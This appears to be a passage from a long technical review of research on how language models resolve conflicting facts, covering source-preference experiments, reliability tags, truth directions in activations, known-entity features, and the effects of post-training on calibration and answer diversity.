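The two formal styles scored about the same against each other, as did the two informal ones. Much of the preference for formal text came from birth dates, and the preference was slight for some other attributes. Like pair accuracy, the scores measure how often one version was more probable than the other, not how much more probable it was.

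The model's preference for newspapers over novels doesn't seem to depend on plain test statements resembling newspaper prose. When Li and colleagues wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, newspapers still scored 64.8 against novels. It is harder to rule out that facts are easier to learn from formal prose. When the training text contained no conflicts, the model learned faster from newspaper and scientific styles and ended up more accurate. Li and colleagues count this as part of the same preference, but ornate wording could also produce it by making the facts harder to pick out.

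The preference was in the same direction in three other models. Newspapers scored 77.3 against social media in Pythia-6.9B, and 57.2 and 60.1 in two Chinese models trained on translated biographies. The preference for newspapers was stronger in larger Pythia models.

### Invented newspapers

Li and colleagues propose that models have these preferences because they learn which features are common in documents that agree with other documents, and then favour facts from documents with those features. To test this, they needed a feature that meant nothing to the model beforehand, so they began some biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two sets, A and B.

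They also divided the invented people into two groups. Each person in the evidence group had one biography from an A newspaper, a contradictory one from a B newspaper, and several more that named no newspaper and matched either the A or the B version in a chosen ratio. Each person in the test group had only the two contradictory biographies. Any preference the model showed between A and B on the test group therefore had to come from what it had learned about newspapers from other people's biographies.

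When the extra biographies were evenly divided, the preference score on the test group was close to 50. As more of them agreed with A, the score for A rose for every attribute. The model had learned more than a list of names, because the same effect appeared when all the biographies cited the same invented newspaper, *Global News*, and the two sets differed only in whether the volume number was below or above 1,000.

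Frequency matching can explain this result if the model applies it across people. Neither the test statements nor the extra biographies named a newspaper, and at the most lopsided ratio, nine in ten of the extra biographies agreed with A. A model that extends this pattern to a new person will favour A's version without needing a separate ability to judge sources. The result also doesn't show whether the model favours the truth, because the experimenters chose which set of newspapers the majority would support.

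Li and colleagues then applied the same method to newspaper and novel styles. Fine-tuning on supporting biographies divided evenly between the two styles lowered the preference for newspapers to about 50, and a nine-to-one majority for the novels reversed it. The novels were as ornate as before, so ease of reading can't fully explain the original preference. The experiment shows only that agreement can create or remove a preference during fine-tuning. The team did not test whether the original preference arose this way during pretraining, because that would have been too expensive, and they warn that results from synthetic biographies may not hold for real text.

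The position of the source may matter too. The model's internal representations of A and B biographies formed separate groups when the newspaper's name came at the start of each biography, but not when it came at the end. A model of this type processes text from left to right, so a name at the end can't affect how it processes the earlier sentences. A source given in a closing footnote may therefore have less influence than one in a headline, although the comparison of positions measured representations, not preference scores.

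### Random tags

A model might also learn to absorb more from some new documents than from others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using random strings of letters in place of source names. They call it implicit meta-learning when ordinary training changes how a model responds to later training without being designed to.

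One experiment used facts about 4,000 famous people, with each name replaced by a random alias. Short "definitions" linked an alias to a name, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra, and each began with one of two tags. The first stage fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on definitions and on separate questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag matched the answers, so a question about what xyz did had the answer "queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never matched, so they didn't help predict the answers.

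The second stage contained only definitions for new aliases and new people, with no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. Afterwards, the model still answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs, each with new random tags. It was larger when the model was asked directly for the name behind an alias.

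The training loss was almost identical for definitions with either tag, but the model made more use of definitions with one of the tags when answering questions. A low loss on a document therefore doesn't show that a model will repeat the document's claims elsewhere.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested imperfectly reliable tags. When a tag was right only half the time, it had no effect. When the reliable tag was right 95 per cent of the time, the model adopted false definitions with that tag more than it adopted true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the training text also contained questions and answers that contradicted the false definitions. A model could therefore learn the rare errors of a source that is usually consistent with other text.

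Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. This is probably partly because larger models know more. A model must have learned that Socrates didn't live in Britain before an answer saying that xyz lived in Britain can count as evidence against defining xyz as Socrates. A far smaller model trained from scratch showed a weak effect on a simpler task about numbers, which needs no such knowledge. The effect also appeared in LLaMA-2-7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. With the same two stages of training, T5-3B clearly showed the effect on one dataset but apparently not on another.

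The second stage also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen, and one result for this tag doesn't fit the simple account. When asked directly for names, the model did better on aliases defined with the new tag than on those defined with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. If the first stage had taught the model to learn more from the reliable source, it should have done better on the aliases with the reliable tag, as it did when they trained on all the data in a single stage. The two-stage experiment therefore shows a gap between the reliable and unreliable tags, but not that the reliable tag made the model learn more. The first stage may have made the model learn less from definitions with either familiar tag, especially the unreliable one.

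The effect also depended on word order. When the direct questions asked for names, it appeared only if the person's name came last in the definition. Names and attributions appear in many orders in natural text, so the effect could be weaker there.

The mechanism remains uncertain. The team examined gradients, the directions in which training adjusts a model's parameters in response to an example. After the first stage, the gradient for a new definition with the reliable tag was closer in direction to the gradients for the matching questions and answers. Training on that definition would therefore also move the model towards the right answers. This describes how the tag could affect learning, but not why the gradients became aligned. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) doesn't repeat the experiment but offers a different interpretation of the results, in which the model infers how reliable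 a source is because reliability best explains the rest of the training text.

### Inferring the kind of author

Few web pages have a simple reliability tag. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that models group authors into "personas" by shared features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. On this hypothesis, a model infers from the context what kind of author is writing and continues the text accordingly. It could then apply what it has learned about truthful authors to subjects on which it has seen little of their writing.

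One experiment used invented arithmetic operators. Each operator had two possible meanings, so applying one to 3 and 2 could give 5 (addition) or 1 (subtraction). The researchers chose at random which meaning to call true. Every equation began with a symbol for its author. Truthful authors used the true meaning at least 80 per cent of the time, and untruthful authors at most 20 per cent.

Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on equations that used four operators and were written by seven authors. In one corpus, two authors were truthful on all four operators and one was untruthful on all four. The other four authors varied in truthfulness and used only three of the operators. The researchers tested what the model would predict when these authors used the fourth. The model favoured the operator's true meaning for the author who had been truthful on the other three,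 and its false meaning for the author who had been untruthful on them.

In a comparison corpus, the three authors who used every operator were each truthful on only two, with little overlap. The true meaning of every operator still appeared in the training text, but no group of authors was consistently truthful. The model's predictions no longer followed a clear pattern. The model even favoured the false meaning for the most truthful of the four test authors, because the other author most similar to that one used the false meaning of that operator.

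These results are good evidence that a model can extend a group's behaviour to a new case, but not that it can detect truth. The researchers assigned the label "true" at random, so swapping the labels would have left the training problem essentially unchanged. Web authors who share a set of false beliefs could form a persona just as easily.

The evidence from a pretrained model is weaker. The researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to 80 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions about popular misconceptions. By their own ratings, the share of truthful answers to the remaining questions rose from 32 to 58 per cent. Fine-tuning on false answers cut it to 7 per cent. The training questions were unrelated to the test questions, so the model could not have learned the test answers from them. Fine-tuning on ordinary question-and-answer data did not produce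 the improvement.

Joshi and colleagues interpret this as a switch to a truthful persona, but they point out that TruthfulQA has superficial patterns a model could exploit, such as "no" often being the correct answer. On a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 31 per cent. Outside TruthfulQA, the evidence that fine-tuning can make a model less truthful is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can make one more truthful.

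Other explanations are possible. Fact-checking sites label some claims as true or false, and a model could learn from those labels. Joshi and colleagues define personas broadly enough to include this, which makes their hypothesis difficult to refute. True answers may also be easier to model than false ones, but the arithmetic experiment excludes this possibility by making both equally difficult. In real text, a true answer can also have an advantage when errors are scattered over many alternatives rather than coherent. The experiment also gives every author a symbol, whereas a model reading the web would have to infer the kind of author from the text.

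### Adding source labels during training

If models can use signs of where a text came from, developers could add those signs deliberately. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that teaching models which sources are reliable could help against misinformation. They also warn that a popular conspiracy theory might have enough consistent support in a corpus to appear reliable.

Metadata conditioning puts information about a document, such as its web address, before its text during training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) added site names such as en.wikipedia.org for the first 90 per cent of training. They used plain documents for the last 10 per cent so that the model would also work without site names. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 per cent on ten benchmarks, compared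 with 55.7 per cent for standard training. The standard model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average.

The labels take little work to add, because web corpora usually include the addresses. But a model trained only on labelled documents averaged 50.3 per cent when tested without labels, so the final stage of training without labels is necessary. The gain was only one point, and scores fell on three of the ten benchmarks. The team ran each experiment once, though they report evidence that results would vary little between runs.

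Replacing each site's name with a random string worked just as well, with an average of 56.7 per cent. The model therefore benefited from seeing which documents came from the same site, and the names did not have to be meaningful. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may organise what it learns better without measuring any source's quality. They compare their method with an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in which a special token in front of biographies helped a model memorise more of them from a mixture with unrelated text.

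A label in the prompt can also change a model's answers. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7 per cent with no label, 60.9 per cent with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 per cent with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. None of the benchmarks tested which source the model's answers followed when it was given contradictory documents. The results from Gao and colleagues therefore support using labels to train more efficiently and steer a model's output, but they don't show that labels help a model resolve conflicts between sources.

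Labels may also make a model worse at working out the type of an unlabeled text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) compared models trained with and without metadata on artificial languages generated by formal grammars. The models trained with metadata were less accurate at inferring the hidden properties of the text from a short prompt, but did about as well as the others with a longer one. This could matter for factual questions, which are often short and seldom mention a source.

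Source-aware training is instead meant to let a model name the training document that supports its answer. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each of 100,000 synthetic documents an identifier. They continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on these documents, then fine-tuned it to answer questions and cite an identifier. The fine-tuning examples came from half of the documents, and the main test used the other half.

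The best results came from repeating the document's identifier after every sentence. When the model trained this way answered a question correctly, its first citation was right 47.3 per cent of the time. It also answered more questions correctly than a model trained without identifiers, 88.8 per cent against 80.9. But the repetition increased the number of training tokens by about 80 per cent and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Placing the identifier only once, at the start or end of a document, did not generally produce correct citations. A single identifier at the end worked if the model first recited the rest of the document, but this made its answers longer.

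When a question has conflicting answers, a citation could at least show the user where one of them came from. Khalifa and colleagues didn't test this, because each fact in their corpus appeared in only one document. To reduce the overhead, they suggest adding identifiers only to sources already considered reliable, such as Wikipedia. People would then choose the sources, so the model would not have to learn which ones to favour.

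### Conflicting sources in a prompt

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested which source a model follows when a prompt contains two conflicting claims. In the fine-tuning experiments, by contrast, the model had to answer from what it had stored, and the test statements usually named no source. The paper tested 13 models and presented each pair of claims in both orders, because a claim's position can also influence the answer. Eleven of the models preferred both types of institutional source to both types of individual source. The models ranked the four types in much the same order, and they also tended to favour more popular sources.

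This pattern resembles the preference for newspapers over social media that Li and colleagues found, but it doesn't replicate their experiment. The models could read the source labels while answering, and post-training may have taught them to defer to institutions. Most models also slightly favoured claims attributed to people with academic titles, to women and to older people, so a preference for one source over another doesn't necessarily reflect accuracy.

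A model could follow the wrong source because it misjudges reliability, or because it makes too little use of a correct judgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) separates these two failures with a benchmark called Learn2Discern. The benchmark attributes altered answers to real news sites and compares the model's behaviour with outside ratings of the sites. Even accurate ratings have limits, because a site that is reliable on politics may be much less reliable on medicine.

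## What happens inside the model when facts compete

Repeated sampling shows how a model spreads probability over the novelist's possible birth years, but not how it arrives at those probabilities. To find out, researchers examine the numbers the model computes between the prompt and the answer, and change some of them to see how the answer changes.

### Reading and changing activations

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and updates it in a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds the result of processing each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token. The values it computes along the way are called its activations.

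The logit lens applies that final conversion to a vector from an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. It is less reliable in early layers.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves some of its activations. They then run the model on another prompt, replace the activations at the same place with the saved ones, and let the model compute the rest as usual. If the output changes, the model's answer depends on what it computed at that place.

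A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, for example to predict whether a statement is true. It computes a weighted sum of the activations, so a successful probe identifies a direction along which true and false statements differ. Its success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers shift the activations along that direction, which they call steering, and check whether the output changes.

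### Two universities for one person

In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) studied intra-memory conflict, the competition between inconsistent facts that a model has stored in its parameters. They invented 2,000 people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography with a different university or employer. For example, Niels Cavalli attended the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. The university names are random strings, so they are very unlikely to occur in the models' earlier training text. The team further trained four open models on all the biographies, and a second copy of each model on only the first biographies.

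Both versions of a conflicting fact appeared equally often, so frequency matching predicts an even split. Each model gave the second biography's answer for about half of the 1,000 people. In GPT-2 XL, the average difference in probability between the two answers was close to zero. The average would also be close to zero if the model were certain of one answer for half of the people and of the other answer for the rest, but then the entropy of its predictions would be low.

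The logit lens showed that entropy fell at the same pace in the conflicted model and its twin through the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers numbered from 0. From layer 40 onwards, the twin's entropy continued to fall towards 0, which means near certainty, while the conflicted model's rose towards 1 bit, the entropy of an even split between two answers. The other three models followed a similar pattern.

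Pham and colleagues conclude that the model's prediction is settled early and that the conflict arises only in the last few layers. The lens can't fully establish this, because earlier layers might contain both facts in a form it doesn't detect.

The team next tried to switch answers from the second biography's version to the first by replacing the output of one attention layer at the last token of the prompt. In ordinary patching, the replacement came from a prompt about another person who had attended the first university and had no conflicting facts. In cross-model patching, it came from the twin model's run on the same prompt. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched when the team patched the most effective layer.

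| Model | Ordinary patching, synthetic conflicts | Cross-model patching, synthetic conflicts | Cross-model patching, real conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 23.5 | 21.4 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 72.6 | 61.9 | 42.5 |
| OPT-2.7B | 64.9 | 66.5 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.6 | 58.6 | 27.4 |

Only the last two columns compare synthetic and real conflicts fairly. In Llama-3.2-1B, cross-model patching's success rate fell from 61.9 to 42.5 per cent. The 72.6 per cent figure comes from ordinary patching, which the team could not use on real conflicts because it requires a similar subject that has the same answer and no conflict.

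The real conflicts concern subjects from DynamicQA, a dataset that includes changing and disputed facts. The team created the contradictions artificially by substituting an alternative answer from the dataset. The models had probably read about these subjects during pretraining, and even the twins may have stored both answers. The scoring also required the whole answer to match for real subjects but only the first token for invented ones. Either the earlier exposure or the stricter scoring could account for some of the drop.

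In every model, patching was most effective at a layer near the end. However, a late patch may work only because it contains the answer. For example, activations from a prompt about a graduate of Ukopnwm probably supply "Ukopnwm" directly. The results therefore show where a model produces its answer, which may not be where it resolves the conflict.

Switching heads off is more informative because it adds nothing to the model. For each person, the team selected the 30 heads that contributed most to each answer, then dropped any that strongly supported both. When they set the remaining heads for the second answer to zero, the model switched to the first answer for 84.0 per cent of people in Llama-3.2-1B and 99.4 per cent in OPT-2.7B. These models must have stored the first answer too, even though they didn't output it. On real conflicts, the same intervention worked in only 20 to 51 per cent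 of cases across the four models.

The most reliable method was JUICE, which runs the model twice and, on the second run, amplifies the heads that favour the desired answer. After the team excluded heads that supported both answers, JUICE switched every model to the desired answer in at least 97 per cent of the synthetic conflicts and 56 to 87 per cent of the real ones. Someone has to choose the desired answer, so JUICE doesn't help determine which fact is correct.

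Pham and colleagues also looked for a universal conflict circuit, one group of components that handles conflicts about any subject. They selected heads that were among the top contributors for at least half of the people. Cross-model patching of these heads switched 5 per cent of synthetic conflicts in GPT-2 XL and 52 per cent in Qwen3-4B, but at most 29 per cent of real conflicts in any model. They suggest that separate circuits retrieve the competing facts and that the strongest signal determines the answer. They acknowledge that their coarse selection of heads could have missed a shared circuit. The interventions also left out the MLPs, which earlier research had linked to factual recall.

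This experiment is closer to the novelist's case than the ones on mathematical problems, but it tests only an even split. If the model outputs the answer with the strongest signal, it should usually output a year with 70 per cent of the mentions rather than one with 20 per cent, but the experiment doesn't show how signal strength depends on the number of mentions.

### A direction for truth or for agreement

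A model that has stored two answers might still represent one of them as true in its activations. Several groups have found that a single direction in activation space can separate true from false statements on subjects as different as arithmetic and capital cities. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) asked why training would produce such a direction when the loss makes no reference to truth.

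One hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a passage has just claimed that the moon landing was a hoax, a claim that the Earth is flat becomes a more likely continuation. A model can therefore lower its loss by keeping track of whether the text so far has been true. This explanation resembles Joshi and colleagues' idea of personas, but it doesn't require truthful and untruthful text to differ in style.

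As evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues used a corpus of 2,913 articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. About 2 per cent of the labelled events were false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This is weaker support than it seems, because the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article accurately reported that a strike did not take place, the strike would be labelled false.

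The main experiment used artificial text, in which each example names a subject and an attribute, then another subject and another attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are the usual ones for their subjects, and otherwise both are random. A model that uses the first pair to judge the second saves up to

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

nats when it predicts the second attribute, assuming that there are many possible attributes. The saving is 0.69 nats if half of the examples are true, but only 0.056 if 99 per cent are.

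A transformer with one layer is enough to do this. Suppose that the first pair is subject x with attribute y. In a simplified version of the model, the pair adds this vector to the activations that predict the second attribute, up to a constant factor:

β₁u(g(x)) − β₂u(y) + α₂e(g⁻¹(y)) − α₁e(x)

Here g(x) is the usual attribute of x, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject that usually has attribute y. Each u is a direction for an attribute, each e is a direction for a subject, and all these directions are at right angles to one another. The four coefficients are positive. If the statement is true, y = g(x), so the first two terms at least partly cancel, and so do the last two. If it is false, nothing cancels, and the squared length of the vector is larger by 2β₁β₂ + 2α₁α₂ than for a true statement. If every coefficient is 1, the length is 0 for a true statement and 2 for a false one.

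The model then rescales its activation vector to a standard length, a step called normalisation. After a true statement, the first pair takes up little of that length, so the part that predicts the second attribute becomes relatively large and the model predicts the usual attribute with confidence. After a false statement, that part is smaller, so the probabilities are more spread out. Normalisation also turns the difference in length into one that a linear probe can detect.

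When the team trained all the parameters of a one-layer model, with ρ at 0.99, the model learned in two phases. It memorised the usual attributes within about 1,000 batches of text, but still predicted the usual attribute with near certainty after a false statement. A direction separating true from false emerged abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the model became less confident after false statements. The direction took longer to appear when false examples were rarer, and didn't appear when there were none.

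Larger models show some of the same behaviour. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B sentences about the languages people speak. The correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. A probe separated true from false statements with more than 95 per cent accuracy in the middle and later layers. Steering the model along the probe's direction, towards the true side, tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences. The direction therefore affects the model's output, at least for this type of fact.

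The two phases were much less distinct in Pythia-6.9B, where recall and the truth signal grew together. The team tested versions of the model saved during pretraining. Between steps 3,000 and 20,000, the share of facts that the model completed correctly rose from 24 to 66 per cent, while a probe's score for telling true contexts from false ones rose from 0.59 to 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. The team also found no sign that normalisation created the signal in this model, where it built up gradually over many layers. The signal can arise as it did in the one-layer model, but larger models may acquire it differently.

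In these experiments, "truth" means agreement within the training text. In the artificial text, the "true" attribute is the one that usually follows a subject. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly describe the signal in pretrained models as consistency with most of the training examples.

The test on Llama-3-8B can't separate truth from agreement, because the correct statements are presumably also the ones that most pages make. Separating them would require testing facts that most pages get wrong, such as those contradicted by popular myths. In the novelist example, a probe would probably classify year A as true even if all 70 mentions came from one careless obituary. The signal might also be weaker than usual, since the one-layer mechanism relies on each subject having one usual attribute.

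### Familiar names and the default to decline

Researchers have also found internal signals that indicate whether a model can recall anything about a person or thing. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma 2 models for details of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two details right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

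They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each activation vector down into a small number of directions from a large learned set. Researchers often call these directions features, and many correspond to something a person can recognise. Some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, whatever the type of entity. In the smaller model, one feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers.

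Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, but steering the chat version with them changed how often it declined to answer. Increasing the unknown-entity feature made the smaller chat model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Post-training therefore seems to have used a signal that pretraining had already produced. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The steering was also strong, at about twice the usual length of the activation vector.

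In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a more interpretable approximation of the model and used it to map which features strengthen or weaken others. They then tested their explanations by changing features in the original model.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the model with Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to it. When the prompt was plain text ending in "plays the sport of", the model continued with "pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, the model replied with an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of him. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this default. For Michael Jordan, features for known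 entities and known answers suppress it, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains that the suppression can misfire when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. In the case that Lindsey and colleagues traced, the model did have other information. A user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher in deep learning, which is the field of training neural networks with many layers. Their explanation has these steps:

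1. The chat format activates the "can't answer" features, as it does for any question.
2. Karpathy's name activates some of the features for known entities and known answers, because the model recognises him.
3. These features suppress the "can't answer" features, even though the model can't reliably recall a paper he wrote.
4. With the default suppressed, the model starts an answer and has to continue with a title. Well-known papers on deep learning are the most plausible candidates.
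5. The model names "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy did not write.

The known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. The model therefore seems to make the mistake because it treats recognizing a person as a sign that it can answer a particular question about them.

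This is detailed evidence from a few prompts. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to present successful cases. They needed strong interventions, and some didn't work as expected. For example, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. They conclude they have found only part of the mechanism.

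Neither study tested people about whom the training text disagrees. A novelist with many mentions would probably activate the known-entity features even if the sources were split 70/20/10 on her birth year, because these features respond to whether the model recognises her, not whether the sources agree. The features would then suppress the default to decline, and the model would answer with one of the years. In Pham and colleagues' models, the conflict became visible only in the last few layers, whereas the known-entity signal in Gemma was already strong in the middle ones. A model may therefore be set to answer before any sign of the disagreement appears, though nobody has traced both signals in the same model.

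## What post-training and scoring do to uncertain answers

A base model trained on the novelist's 70/20/10 split should give each birth year a probability close to its share of the mentions. An assistant asked for the birth year tends to give one year, and often the same year however many times the user asks. Post-training accounts for much of the difference. Developers usually begin with demonstrations, which are example conversations for the model to imitate. They then use preferences, which are pairs of responses where a person or another model has picked the better one, and rewards, which are scores for the model's own responses.

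### How several answers become one

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on demonstrations with the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so it still favours frequency matching. But the frequencies now come from the demonstrations, which typically pair each question with one direct answer and no rival dates. If every question appears once, with one answer, the loss never penalises a model for being certain of that answer.

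Preference training often uses a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each pair of responses, it computes a margin, m, which measures how far training has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's. The loss is

ln(1 + e^(−m))

The loss is 0.69 when the margin m is 0, 0.13 when m is 2 and 0.02 when m is 4. If raters compared the same two responses many times and chose the first response 70 per cent of the time, the best margin would be ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If a pair has only one verdict, widening the margin always lowers the loss a little, so no finite margin is best.

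Raters' tastes can also sharpen a distribution. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to favour responses that base models find more probable, even among equally correct ones. Many training methods maximise the average reward minus β·KL(q‖p), where p is the starting model's distribution, q is the trained model's and β sets how strongly the method resists change. The best q is then proportional to p(y)·e^(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the reward for response y. If the raters' taste for the typical adds α ln p(y) to the reward, this becomes

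q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β)

When α equals β, the effect is the same as sampling from the base model at a temperature of 0.5. This turns a 70/20/10 split into 91/7/2, even though no rater checked the year. The evidence on taste concerns whole responses, so the effect on a single date may be smaller.

Rewarding correct answers pushes a model more strongly toward the majority answer. Suppose a model sees many questions whose answers split 70/20/10 in the training text, and each answer is right as often as its share suggests. Always giving the majority answer then earns more reward on average than sampling from the split, just as it matches more of the mentions. Unless something counteracts this pressure, training will move all the probability to the majority answer.

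### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Two studies from 2024 examined what happens when demonstrations contain facts the model has not learned. Both used models that developers have since replaced.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, sorted factual questions by how reliably a base model could already answer them, then fine-tuned the model on mixtures with different shares of new facts. The model learned the new facts more slowly than it learned to answer from facts it already had. As it learned the new facts, it answered more questions wrongly, including questions about facts it had known before. Kalai and colleagues report that hallucination first fell and then rose, which suggests that stopping fine-tuning early avoids much of the harm.

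Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that as test questions became less familiar, the model's answers moved towards the responses that fine-tuning had paired with unfamiliar examples. When those examples had specific answers, the model produced specific guesses. When the researchers changed the responses to "I don't know", the model gave that response to unfamiliar test questions.

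Later work supports parts of both accounts without repeating the experiments. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a small model on facts about new people, it also lost older facts. But it lost them before it had learned much about the new people, whereas in Gekhman's experiments the damage grew as the model learned. The default of declining to answer that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared in the chat format but not in plain text. This would follow from Kang's account if the developer's demonstrations paired unfamiliar names with refusals, but Lindsey's team did not vary the demonstrations to check.

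### Calibration before and after

The best evidence on base models comes from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 responses to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted together. They took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

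Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including small ones that got many questions wrong. Many post-trained versions were overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained only on demonstrations were better calibrated than a version also trained with DPO.

Their explanation extends the argument from loss. Suppose a model is 70 per cent confident on a set of questions but right on only 60 per cent of them. Counting only whether the answer falls in the top group, its average loss is 0.696 nats, and lowering its confidence to 60 per cent would reduce this to 0.673. Pretraining should achieve such an easy gain, provided the model can predict which answers it is likely to give before it writes the first word. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that perfect calibration of this kind is equivalent to having no such gains left,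 but they only conjecture that pretraining achieves them. The argument doesn't cover DPO or rewards, which optimise something else, or models that reason step by step, which may not be able to predict their answers in advance. On school mathematics, base models that reasoned were underconfident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but often had only a weak plurality.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted confident errors on 22,267 trivia questions. They classed an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities was at least 0.95. The table compares versions of Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a version from each stage of post-training. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

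| Stage | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Llama-3.1-8B) | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After demonstrations | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| After rewards for verified answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Confident errors rose nearly fourteenfold, but confident correct answers also rose almost fourfold. A three-token answer at the threshold has a total probability of only 86 per cent, so we should expect some confident answers to be wrong. The last column still suggests growing overconfidence, though milder than the raw count of errors implies.

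The preprint's figures are inconsistent and warrant caution. The increase in confident errors for Qwen3-8B is 35 times in one table and 10 times in another. The tables also conflict on whether post-trained models are more or less accurate than their base models. In all the tables, though, fully post-trained models made more confident errors.

The chat format explains only part of the increase. Three post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions when Huang and colleagues gave both the same plain prompts. The format may also matter because instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when it comes from the user, according to a finding cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

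Repeated sampling can separate a well-attested birth year from an invented one in a base model, but it works less well in a post-trained model. Huang and colleagues found that, at a temperature of 0.7, post-trained models consistently repeated 68 per cent of their confident errors. They also measured how well disagreement among samples identifies wrong answers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for post-trained ones. They tested open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

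### Where variety disappears

Whether demonstrations or preferences do more to narrow a model's answers seems to depend on the training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, by sampling 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measuring how much the outputs differed in meaning.

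The "Think" version learned from reasoning examples written by only two other models. It kept 38 per cent of the base model's diversity after the demonstration stage and ended with the same share. The "Instruct" version, which used a wider range of sources, kept 62 per cent after demonstrations, 39 per cent after DPO and 34 per cent at the end. Versions that went straight from pretraining to rewards kept 93 per cent on average, so rewards alone need not reduce diversity.

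On programming and mathematics tasks, part of this loss of diversity was beneficial because it came from eliminating wrong outputs. On TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions, the Think version's diversity fell by 79 per cent, but the measure doesn't show whether the remaining answers were true. It also compares whole responses, so it can't directly show what happens to a 70/20/10 split.

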